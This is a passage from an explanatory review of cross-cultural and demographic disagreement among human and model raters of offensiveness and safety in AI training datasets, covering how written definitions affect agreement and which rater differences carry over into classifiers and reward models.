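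These justifications show how one score can combine two qualities. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. When raters gave Gemini a low score, 28% of their justifications mentioned a secular or Western framing and 6% mentioned mistakes about scripture or facts. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%. A developer who trained a model on the scores alone couldn't tell whether the model needed different values or better knowledge of the Quran.

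Raters' scores were within one point of each other about three quarters of the time. In the 50 most disputed cases, at least one rater gave the reply a 1 and another gave it a 5, usually with a coherent argument on each side. They disagreed most often about whether an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views even-handedly. Raters seem to weight even-handedness differently, with one counting it in a reply's favour and another counting it against.

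Altinisik and colleagues don't compare the five countries, so it is unknown whether such disputes divide raters by country. They chose topics on which Arab and Western expectations differ sharply, so the dataset is not a good guide to differences between, say, Algerians and Syrians. They also asked raters about the norms of an audience, and a rater can recognise a norm without sharing it.

### Different words, different questions

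These results are hard to combine into a ranking of how strict each country is, because the studies asked such different questions. Raters in India tended to be stricter in D3CODE and DIASAFETY-CC, and in DICES the estimate for South Asian men was in the same direction, though its interval included zero. A general readiness to flag things would explain this pattern, but it could also be a coincidence.

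Suppose a chatbot recommends a brand of running shoes. DICES raters could mark the reply unsafe, because one of their questions covers promotion of products. Hardly anyone would call it offensive, and the DIASAFETY-CC guidelines give no reason to reject it. The hesitant advice about steroids is unsafe in DIASAFETY-CC, but in DICES its label would depend on whether a rater thought it false or likely to cause immediate harm. The label for a crude joke depends on Feinberg's distinction between harm and offence.

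"Harmful" can also describe a category of content rather than a particular text. In a 2021 study, Jiang and colleagues asked people in eight countries to judge the severity of 66 kinds of harmful online content. Davani and colleagues note that the study found differences between countries. Respondents can't misread slang in this kind of survey because it contains no posts, but they have to imagine examples. One person asked about threats might picture an angry comment about football, while another pictures a message from an armed group. Such surveys can still help distinguish weights from thresholds because, like Kato's adjective task, they show how people rank things.

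### The rater's country and the language of the text

When an Egyptian and a New Zealander disagree about an English comment, the cause could be Egyptian norms or the difficulty of judging tone in a foreign language. D3CODE let raters answer "I do not understand this message", which should have helped to separate these causes. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that Vietnamese and Chinese raters failed to understand English internet comments only a third as often as Americans did. Perhaps fluent readers are better at noticing that they have missed something, or some raters were reluctant to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues excluded these answers, but they could not remove ratings from people who had guessed at a comment's meaning.

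CREHate, a dataset by Lee and colleagues (2024), comes closer to keeping language constant. People in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled English posts for hate speech. Ajayi and colleagues report that all five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and that much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of sarcasm and different opinions on divisive topics.

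The 56.2% agreement in CREHate counts only posts on which all five countries agreed. If every country gives a post a yes-or-no label, a post without consensus splits either four to one or three to two. Four of the ten possible pairs of countries disagree in the first case, and six in the second. On average, then, a pair of countries disagreed on between 17.5% and 26.3% of posts. Noise alone can produce a similar rate, since two random sets of three US raters would disagree on roughly a quarter of the *ModelCitizens* posts. Measuring how much nationality adds would require comparing two sets of raters from the same country in CREHate. Many of the posts also came from a collection that mostly represents North America, so a South African fluent in English could still miss a reference to American politics.

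As with "polite" and *teineina*, bilingual raters could help separate the effects of language and nationality. Bilingual Egyptians could rate half of the comments in English and half in Arabic. Egyptians who speak only Arabic could rate the Arabic versions, to show whether those who speak English are typical of their country.

### English-speaking volunteers as stand-ins for a country

The annotators in D3CODE are probably not typical of their countries. D3CODE accepted only people who rated their own English as highly proficient, which excludes few people in New Zealand but most people in China or Brazil. The annotators from countries like these are probably more educated than most people there and more used to English-language media, which could make countries look more alike than they are.

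The researchers also recruited by place of residence. Of the 516 people in the Arab region, 291 lived in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals. Without data on the raters' nationalities, we cannot tell how many in this group were Arabs. The "North America" group was more than two thirds Canadian. In DIASAFETY-CC, four of the six volunteers lived outside their country of birth, though none had been away for more than five years.

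Differences in raters' ages also complicate comparisons between individual countries. In D3CODE, 74% of the raters in Ghana were aged 18 to 30, compared with 13% in Japan. The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender and social status one at a time. But they could not control for factors they did not ask about, such as caste, which might greatly affect how Indian raters judge an insult.

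Davani and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They chose this sample to study the English-speaking online workers who label data for AI companies, and it suits that purpose. Their results show that a company can get different labels by moving its hiring from Australia to Egypt, but not what Australians and Egyptians in general find offensive.

Even a perfect national sample would be a poor guide to how individuals rate, because country and region account for only about 8% of the lasting differences between raters, on D3CODE's figures. National averages could still matter for a product with millions of users, provided they reflect something besides age or class. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, report that groups of culturally similar countries explain some variation in safety ratings beyond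 standard demographic traits. However, most of the safety datasets they reviewed don't record where the raters came from.

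## Pooled reanalyses: how much disagreement follows group lines

Several research teams have reanalysed existing datasets to estimate how much of the disagreement between raters follows group lines and how much is between individuals. Each team applied a single method to all the datasets it used.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that recorded both where the raters came from and standard demographic traits such as age and gender. Of 1,062 candidate records, eight qualified. They include D3CODE, DICES, CREHate and the 2021 survey about 66 kinds of harmful content.

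The researchers placed each rater in a cultural zone, such as "Confucian" or "English-Speaking". The zones come from a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security and survival to valuing self-expression. A zone can include countries that are far apart. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

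Saakyan and colleagues then fitted multilevel models with offsets for raters and items. Adding the zone to models that already used demographic traits improved predictions in six datasets.

| Dataset | What people rated | Did zone improve prediction? | Reduction in rater variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot replies | Yes | 6.5% |
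| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | Yes | 4.8% |
| 2021 survey | Severity of kinds of content | Yes | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | 2.1% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot replies | Yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | No | None |

The average reduction across all eight is 4.6% of the lasting differences between raters, which are only part of the variation in ratings. In D3CODE, rater offsets make up about 22% of the total variance, so cultural zone explains only about 1% of the total.

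The result for CulturalFrames is the least trustworthy, because raters from each culture judged a different set of images. If one culture's images were more stereotypical, its raters would look stricter. Without that dataset, the average falls to 2.7%. The significance tests also treat every rater as independent evidence about a zone, even when only one or two countries in that zone were sampled. In DICES, India and the United States are the only countries representing their zones.

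Opposite differences can also cancel out in group averages. Across all of D3CODE, women rated comments only 0.03 points more offensive than men did, which is not significant. But women's ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in English-speaking countries and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. D3CODE was the only dataset in which combinations of zone and demographics clearly improved prediction. It was also the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone, so similar effects may have been undetectable in the others.

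### How big a gap is 5% of the variance?

Five percent sounds negligible, but it can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose two groups are equally large and their averages are d standard deviations apart. Each group's average is then d/2 from the overall average, so the share of variance between the groups is:

share = (d / 2)², which means d = 2 · √share

If group membership explains 5% of the variance, the two groups' averages differ by nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.45). If strictness also follows a bell curve, about 21% of the stricter group will be more than one standard deviation stricter than the overall average, roughly twice the 10% in the other group.

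With more than two groups, the most extreme groups can be further apart. Cultural zone explains about 5% of rater variance in D3CODE, but raters in the African-Islamic zone averaged 0.49 points higher than raters in the Confucian zone, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the rater offsets.

The share also depends on how large each group is. If a group makes up a fraction q of the raters, the formula becomes:

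share = q · (1 − q) · d²

A minority that makes up 5% of the raters could differ from everyone else by one standard deviation and still account for less than 5% of the variance. A low share of variance in a mostly White or mostly American sample is therefore weak evidence that small groups rate the same way as the majority.

As with the gaps in POPQUORN, a zone's higher average could reflect a lower threshold or just a habit of choosing higher numbers.

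### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items, which could reveal more about meaning. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values were more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. A dataset without those raters would label the item safe.

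The test first estimates the probability, H, that more than half of a quadrant's whole population would call the item unsafe. It starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and updates this assumption using the quadrant's actual ratings. The sensitivity score for a quadrant is:

S = H · (1 − H₁) · (1 − H₂) · …

H₁, H₂ and so on are the probabilities for the other quadrants with at least three raters. The item is culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

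In one example from D3CODE, a commenter calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will take to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found this offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. H is 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984 for the group of five and 0.5⁹ = 0.002 for the group of eight, so the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

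An average of about 10% of items passed this test across six datasets, with 10.9% passing in D3CODE and 13.1% in DICES. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the average fell to 3.4%. These are shares of all items tested, although Saakyan and colleagues describe the 10% in their conclusion as the share of unsafe items that would be missed.

The problem is that items can pass by chance. Suppose two groups have three raters each, and 40% of the people in both populations would call an item unsafe. The groups don't differ at all, but the item will pass whenever the "unsafe" votes split 2–0, 3–0 or 3–1 between them. The probability of this is:

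2 · (0.288 · 0.216 + 0.064 · 0.216 + 0.064 · 0.432) = 0.21

So 21% of such items would pass, about twice the rate that Saakyan and colleagues found. If the true unsafe rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no difference between the groups, about 13% of items would pass. Far fewer items would pass the stricter cut-off of 0.7, because only a 3–0 split exceeds it, and that happens for 2.8% of items with a true rate of 0.4.

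Most items in the real datasets had more raters than this, which makes accidental passes rarer for items that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but not for items on which both populations are evenly divided. About 31% of those will pass however many people rate them, because one sample will often fall just above half and the other just below. D3CODE may contain many items that are almost evenly divided, because the analysis counts any rating above "not offensive at all" as unsafe.

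Saakyan and colleagues report how the rate changes with different cut-offs, but not how many items would pass if quadrants made no difference. They could estimate this by shuffling the quadrant labels among raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and counting how many items pass. Until someone does this, the 10% figure is not good evidence of how often cultures disagree about an item.

Chance probably doesn't explain all the disagreement between groups, though. In DICES, Indian raters alone judged 107 items unsafe, while US raters alone judged 23 unsafe. Two groups of similar size with the same views should produce similar numbers. But the imbalance could also arise if Indian raters were simply stricter about everything, in which case the "culturally sensitive" items would be those that fell between the two groups' thresholds.

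### Comparisons with random groups

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, compared real groups with random ones. They measured polarization by how far the ratings of a comment depart from a single peak. If men cluster around one rating and women around another, the ratings are polarized overall but not within either gender, so gender explains the polarization.

They then asked whether some polarization can't be explained by any grouping of raters, known or unknown. In two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, they tried every group of at least three raters, and some comments remained polarized in every group. In DICES, which has about 70 or more raters per conversation, they always found a group without polarization.

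The number of raters could produce this contrast even if disagreement did follow group lines. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Any three of them will have a gap in their ratings, so every possible group of three is polarized. A few more raters would probably include three who agree. DICES raters could answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure", so any seven of them must include three who gave the same answer, and those three form a group without polarization. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the unexplained polarization may come from having so few raters. The finding shows only that five ratings are too few to trace a disagreement to a group.

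In their second analysis, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared the polarization within each demographic group with that of random groups of the same size. They concluded that race and gender consistently contribute to polarization. However, the effect for African American raters was negative in one part of DICES (−0.04) and positive in the other (0.09).

The significance test is also too lenient. It compares the observed value with the average of the shuffled values. More shuffles make that average more precise, so with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant. One significant effect was −0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test also shuffles within each comment separately, so it doesn't preserve individual raters' habits across comments. A few unusual people who rated many comments could therefore produce what looks like a group effect.

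### Predicting a person from a group

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. In the example of two groups that differ by 0.45 standard deviations, a randomly chosen member of the stricter group is stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 63% of the time, so treating every member of the stricter group as strict would often be wrong.

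Matthias Orlikowski and others named a 2023 paper after this fallacy. They added information about demographic groups to a model that learned each rater's habits. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* that this did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale. They combined five datasets, including the politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, to get 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary rater ID.

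When the model's training data included other ratings by the same people, demographic traits improved its predictions somewhat. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding traits to the ID numbers made little difference. For people with no ratings in the training data, traits gave almost no benefit over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the traits to recognise individuals. If a dataset contains only one Black woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, those four facts identify her as well as an ID number would. The researchers compared raters whose combination of traits was unique with raters whose combination was common. The traits helped considerably for the first group but gave no consistent benefit for the second, as one would expect if the model had learned how individuals rate rather than how demographic groups do.

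Information about a person's views can also predict their judgments better than their demographics can. Henderson and colleagues used a model to predict how Reddit users would judge who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. They gave it up to five of each user's earlier comments and scored its predictions for both verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 56.0 without any comments, 58.6 with comments that disclosed demographic facts (the best of four types of personal information), and 62.6 with the five comments most similar to the conflict, whatever they disclosed.

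There are reasons not to conclude from this that groups are irrelevant. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others found the opposite: demographic traits improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. *Beyond Demographics* used only raters who lived in the United States, so it did not measure differences between countries. If groups explain about 5% of the variance, we should expect poor predictions for individuals even when group averages are nearly half a standard deviation apart.

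### Why averages are easier to predict

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this last reply in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They divide each rating of a text into a baseline shared by everyone, a deviation linked to the rater's demographic profile, and an individual remainder. They then estimate how much of the variation among ratings of the same item each demographic trait explains. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES.

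These estimates include a correction for chance, which matters a lot when each item has few raters. If 33 people rate an item and a researcher sorts them at random into eight "regions", the regions will explain about 22% of the variation on average. Raters from the same group also agreed only slightly more often than raters from different groups. The largest difference was 3.1 percentage points, with overall agreement between 63% and 71%.

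Small differences between groups are easier to detect in averages. If the individual remainders are independent with variance σ², their average over n raters has variance σ²/n. Averaging doesn't shrink a difference between groups, because every member of a group shares it.

For example, suppose 35% of one group and 45% of another equally large group would call a text offensive. Someone who doesn't know which group a sample of raters comes from does best by predicting 40%, while someone who does know can predict 35% for the first group and 45% for the second. The table shows the expected squared error of each prediction.

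| Raters in the sample | Error without knowing the group | Error knowing the group | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.2375 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.0120 | 0.0095 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 51% |

The groups differ by the same ten points in every row. Knowing the group barely helps predict one person's answer, but it halves the error in predicting the average of 100 people.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used language models to predict ratings. For models trained on the task, demographic profiles did not improve predictions of individual ratings. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all the raters of a text, adding profiles reduced the squared error from 0.120 to 0.095. Having the model also reason about how the rater's background might affect their judgment reduced it to 0.075.

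However, profiles might produce this pattern simply by making the model's outputs vary, even if the model has learned nothing about demographics. The trained models output only "offensive" or "not offensive", and without a profile they output the same label for every rater of a text. Suppose 30% of raters find a text offensive. A model that outputs "not offensive" for everyone predicts an average of 0, with a squared error of 0.09. A model that outputs "offensive" for a random 20% of raters predicts an average of 0.2, with a squared error of 0.01. The second model predicts the average better, but it matches 62% of individual raters' answers, compared with 70% for the first.

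Two details of the results support this suspicion. The error fell most for averages over all the raters of a text, where differences between groups should largely cancel out. And σ²/n is the same with and without profiles, so a smaller value makes an improvement easier to see but can't make it larger in absolute terms. Giving the model other raters' profiles would show how much of the benefit comes from real demographic information.

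Some of Wang and colleagues' other tests are less open to this objection. In one, models had to predict which groups tend to find texts more offensive than other raters do. Models that reasoned about the rater's background did this better than models that only received the profile. In another, models had to predict when a group would depart from its usual tendency, as when normally lenient raters object to a particular text. Models that reasoned about background without training on the task got the direction right more often than chance, but by less than four percentage points. Differences in weighting and reading should both appear in this last test, but a difference in threshold can too, because a stricter group disagrees with others mainly about borderline texts.

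## Tests of written definitions and instructions

Defining a vague label may not stop raters from disagreeing about it. In D3CODE, the regional differences remained among raters who were given a definition of "extremely offensive". But that definition covered only one end of a scale, and other projects have given raters much more guidance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI told their raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had online workers chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, while in the other they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset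 would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks.

The workers still got some guidance. A guide to the first task told them not to reward invented facts and said the assistant should be polite and refuse highly inappropriate requests. The instructions for the second task were to get "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" responses from the model. This wording treats offence and harm as a single target, although Feinberg distinguished between them.

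In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting dataset. They sorted the workers' attempts at provocation into ten clusters: racist language, offensive language, violence, theft, other illegal activities, drugs, sexual content, privacy, harmful pranks and irrelevant messages. The clusters are an imperfect guide to what the workers would call harmful. For example, one worker asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and may have been hoping for a swear word.

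The auditors also read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had judged the less harmful of a pair. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined to go along with the provocation or explained the problem with it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a proper answer, and 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. These figures depend on the auditors' judgment of what is acceptable, but they illustrate why pairwise choices can't reveal a rater's threshold for "harmful".

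*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the written instructions OpenAI gave its raters for the final evaluations. As the instructions define the terms, a helpful reply follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. A truthful reply is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless reply causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people's wellbeing depends on.

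When these qualities conflicted, raters were usually supposed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But they were to prefer a much more helpful reply that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine. Raters labelling the same project's training data had been told to put helpfulness first. So the instructions changed how much each quality counted towards a "better" reply.

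The definition of "harmless" would settle only some of the cases about Elena, the climber. The crude joke about dead climbers is harmful, because the instructions list offensive language among the things to avoid. The accurate reply about the avalanche-prone gully is harder to classify, because the definition explains "harmless" in terms of "harm" and leaves open whether a reply causes an injury if the user knowingly took the risk. A rater who favours the counterfactual account and one who favours Feinberg's could both cite the definition in support.

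Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark replies as "potentially harmful" earlier in their project, but dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of choices. Anthropic's figure compares workers with researchers, and the two companies' raters judged different replies, so the difference may not be due to OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI had also selected its training raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, but this can't explain the higher agreement in the second group, who took no screening test.

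Clear instructions didn't produce full agreement either. All 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey said they understood from the instructions what to do, yet pairs of raters still disagreed on roughly a quarter of the choices.

### The same posts under three instructions

In a controlled experiment for *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 UK raters into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers had picked difficult tweets, on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

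The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition that required the post to be abusive and to either target a protected group or attack someone for belonging to one. The third made the same decision using detailed guidelines. The table shows how often pairs of raters agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale like alpha's.

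| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement would be about 73.9% if three of the 20 raters dissented on every post, and about 93.7% if one rater dissented on six out of every ten posts and nobody dissented on the rest.

Raters giving one answer more often doesn't fully explain the increase. Kappa, like alpha, allows for chance agreement. The values in the table imply that chance agreement rose by only about four percentage points, from 67% to 71%, while observed agreement rose by 20.

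The short definition made no difference, probably because deciding whether a post is "abusive" is about as hard as deciding whether it is "hateful". The first two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with the short definition relied on their personal views. The result matters because raters for many datasets get little more than a sentence or two of guidance.

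Unlike the group with the short definition, the group with the detailed guidelines was also told to disregard personal feelings about whether a post was hateful. This instruction may have contributed to the increase, although it seems unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself.

The experiment also can't show whether guidelines remove differences between countries, because all the raters lived in the UK. In DIASAFETY-CC, the three Nigerian volunteers received written guidelines but reached a kappa of only 0.19.

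### What agreement with a rule proves

Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive because it surveys what raters believe. They call the approach with guidelines prescriptive because it asks raters to apply one specified belief. High agreement under a prescriptive approach is good evidence that raters understood and followed the rule, but no evidence that the rule matches what the word means to them.

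Suppose a developer tells the invented Groups A, B and C that a text is polite if and only if it is deferential. All three groups will label the four texts identically, and alpha will rise to 1. But members of Group A will still think a friendly text is polite when they aren't applying the rule. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't show that the groups mean the same thing by "polite", since the developer could also get it by defining a polite text as one with an even number of words.

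Researchers could test whether a rule fits by asking the same people whether a post meets the criteria and whether they would call it hateful. If the two answers often differed, the rule would poorly describe what those people mean by the word. Röttger and colleagues have published their data, so someone could start by comparing the majority labels of the personal-judgment group with those of the group that had detailed guidelines. The agreement figures alone don't show whether the two groups reached the same verdicts.

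Raters given detailed guidelines agreed closely, roughly as Hare would have predicted for a thick term such as "hateful". McDowell's defenders could reply that the raters had learned to follow the guidelines without learning what the word means.

No guidelines cover every case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts may disagree about what counts as hate speech even under criminal law, where the definitions should be strictest.

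### Language models as readers of the rules

AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. During training, developers use language models for much of the work of judging replies against these documents. A definition that human raters can apply consistently is therefore of limited use if models interpret it in different ways.

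Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models from different companies the full Model Spec and asked them whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. The replies were to user requests that forced a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Pairs of these three models agreed about 70% of the time (kappa 0.42), and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the Spec's principles differently.

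These differences can greatly change an evaluation's conclusions. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models' replies failed the check 9.7% of the time when the judges took a majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough. The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the judges would presumably agree more about everyday ones.

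*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar disagreements among five judge models over whether replies complied with a constitution's rules. The verdicts also depended on how the researchers told the models to interpret a rule. Without such instructions, the models' verdicts were often closest to those they gave when told to read the rules broadly. So a written definition can introduce disagreement, because judges who understand a reply in the same way may interpret the rule differently.

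Some of this disagreement is inconsistency. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), different models applied the same short principles to pairs of replies. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs 80.5% of the time. Inconsistency alone would therefore be expected to produce 19.5 points of the 27.8% disagreement between models, leaving less than a third of it for lasting differences in interpretation. A revised method that produced clearer but more complex principles raised agreement between models by less than one percentage point.

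Much longer definitions seem to work better. At the technology company Cisco, Berlin and Swanda wrote a separate document for each category of harmful content (*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, 2026). The one on harassment has over 300 lines of criteria, exceptions and examples. Three people and three models used these documents to judge whether anyone in a conversation was trying to cause harm. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous answer.

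| Category | Three people | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The test used only 392 conversations, so the gap for harassment amounts to about two conversations and the gap for hate speech to about four. Only the result for non-violent crime clearly favours the models. They did better there partly because people often filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, when they should have considered every category separately. Better training might correct this mistake.

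Berlin and Swanda tested short definitions only on models, not on people. Given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations contained harassing material, compared with 1.5 of every 1,000 when given the long document.

Some of this improvement may come from the long definition applying to fewer conversations. It excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI, for example, so both models should answer "no" more often. If each model flags only two conversations in 1,000, they can disagree about at most four, even if they never flag the same one. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as alpha, would show how much of the improvement remains.

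In many of the remaining disagreements, each model cited a different passage of the same document. Berlin and Swanda had tried to specify how cautious a judge should be, using levels such as "high" and "moderate", but the models interpreted these levels differently. The documents settled many questions about which features count, but the models still applied different thresholds.

### Rating safety and cultural appropriateness separately

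Another approach is to split an overloaded word into several labels. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with an image, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Giving someone a clock is physically harmless, but it is taboo in Chinese cultural contexts because the Chinese phrase for it sounds like one for attending a funeral.

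Three local raters judged each reply in the human-labelled part of the dataset. They first marked it safe or unsafe, using a list of hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and then marked it culturally appropriate or inappropriate. Both judgments used local standards, so a reply that encouraged someone to pack an e-cigarette could be unsafe in Singapore, where importing one is illegal, and safe elsewhere. This resembles the contextualist suggestion of asking whether an email would be polite in a Tokyo office.

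In principle, the split should help when raters agree about a reply but disagree about what the word means. Suppose Meg and Owen both think that recommending the clock is rude but not dangerous. If there is only one label, Meg might call the reply unsafe because she counts rudeness as harm, while Owen calls it safe. A separate label for rudeness would let them give the same answers on both labels.

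Parrish and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because nobody rated the replies on a single combined scale. Across the two scales, alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, and between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. This gap may be due to the choice of raters rather than the language, since a company recruited the raters for the English prompts, while members of the research team rated the Korean ones. Researchers could measure the effect of splitting the scale by randomly assigning raters from the same country to use either one scale or two.

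The two scales also overlap, because the most severe level of each includes breaking strict local laws. In an example written to guide automated judges, a chatbot tells a user in Taiwan that a pit bull could make a wonderful pet, and the reply gets the worst score on both scales. Raters who disagreed about the law could therefore give different scores on both scales.

Pluralis also reports less encouraging results for models as judges than Berlin and Swanda do. Parrish and colleagues gave a group of models the definitions and 70 examples, and adjusted the instructions to bring the models' answers closer to people's. When judging chatbots that rarely broke the rules, the models still missed between 61% and 68% of the violations people found. Models can apply a text consistently and still disagree with the people whose judgments it was meant to express.

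### The author's choice

The writer of a definition makes a choice that raters would otherwise make for themselves, and that choice can change many labels. Berlin and Swanda had a single model, GPT-5.4, label the same conversations using six definitions of each category, four of them from other organisations' published lists. For hate speech, the choice of definition changed no more than 2% of the labels. For non-violent crime, any two definitions led to different labels for at least 21% of conversations, and some pairs did so for well over half. Raters who closely followed any one definition might agree with each other often, but classifiers trained on the resulting datasets would be quite different.

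A prescriptive dataset also doesn't show how many raters would have chosen another meaning. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, people can read a written rule and object to it. They couldn't do this with the meaning of "harmful" in Anthropic's 2022 data, which the auditors had to infer from the workers' messages and choices.

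## Classifiers and reward models tested across groups

When a developer trains a model on people's ratings, some differences between groups of raters carry over into the model and others disappear. The invented Groups A, B and C illustrate which differences carry over. A and C both weigh deference and friendliness equally, but C has a higher threshold. B has the same threshold as A but counts only deference.

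### Which differences survive training

A classifier learns both the weights and the threshold of the annotators who labeled its training data. Classifiers trained on A's and C's labels would both give deference and friendliness equal weight and would differ only in the constant in their formulas, which a developer could correct for by moving the cutoff. Changing the cutoff would not turn A's classifier into B's, because A's gives the same score to a text that is only deferential, (1, 0), and one that is only friendly, (0, 1), while B calls only the first polite.

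A reward model inherits only the weights. If w stands for a group's weights and t for its threshold, the group's score for a reply x is r(x) = w · x − t, so the gap between two replies, a and b, is:

r(a) − r(b) = (w · a − t) − (w · b − t)

= w · (a − b)

The threshold cancels, so the probability of choosing reply a depends only on this gap. A and C share the same weights and therefore make the same choices, while B's choices differ. A habit of giving everything high scores also cancels. So does a threshold that depends on the user's question, because both replies answer the same question. A group that is especially strict about medical advice will still prefer the same medical replies as a more lenient group with the same weights.

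Developers sometimes build pairs from yes-or-no labels of single texts, and the result still holds in this example. A calls three of the four texts polite, which gives three pairs in which a polite text beats (0, 0). C calls only (1, 1) polite, which gives three pairs in which (1, 1) beats each of the others. The pairs are mostly different, but the differences a − b are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for both groups, so a reward model that adds up weighted features would learn the same weights from either group. B's labels produce a pair in which (1, 0) beats (0, 1), which neither A's nor C's labels do. Real texts won't match this neatly, and a group that calls every text polite supplies no pairs.

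The threshold matters again if a developer uses the reward on its own, for instance by discarding every reply that scores below 2.

### Toxicity classifiers in use

If raters misunderstand a dialect and label it offensive, a classifier trained on their labels will associate the features of that dialect with offence. Two research teams, one of them Sap and colleagues, reported this kind of bias in 2019. Mire, Aysola and colleagues recount in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) that toxicity detection systems were more likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English.

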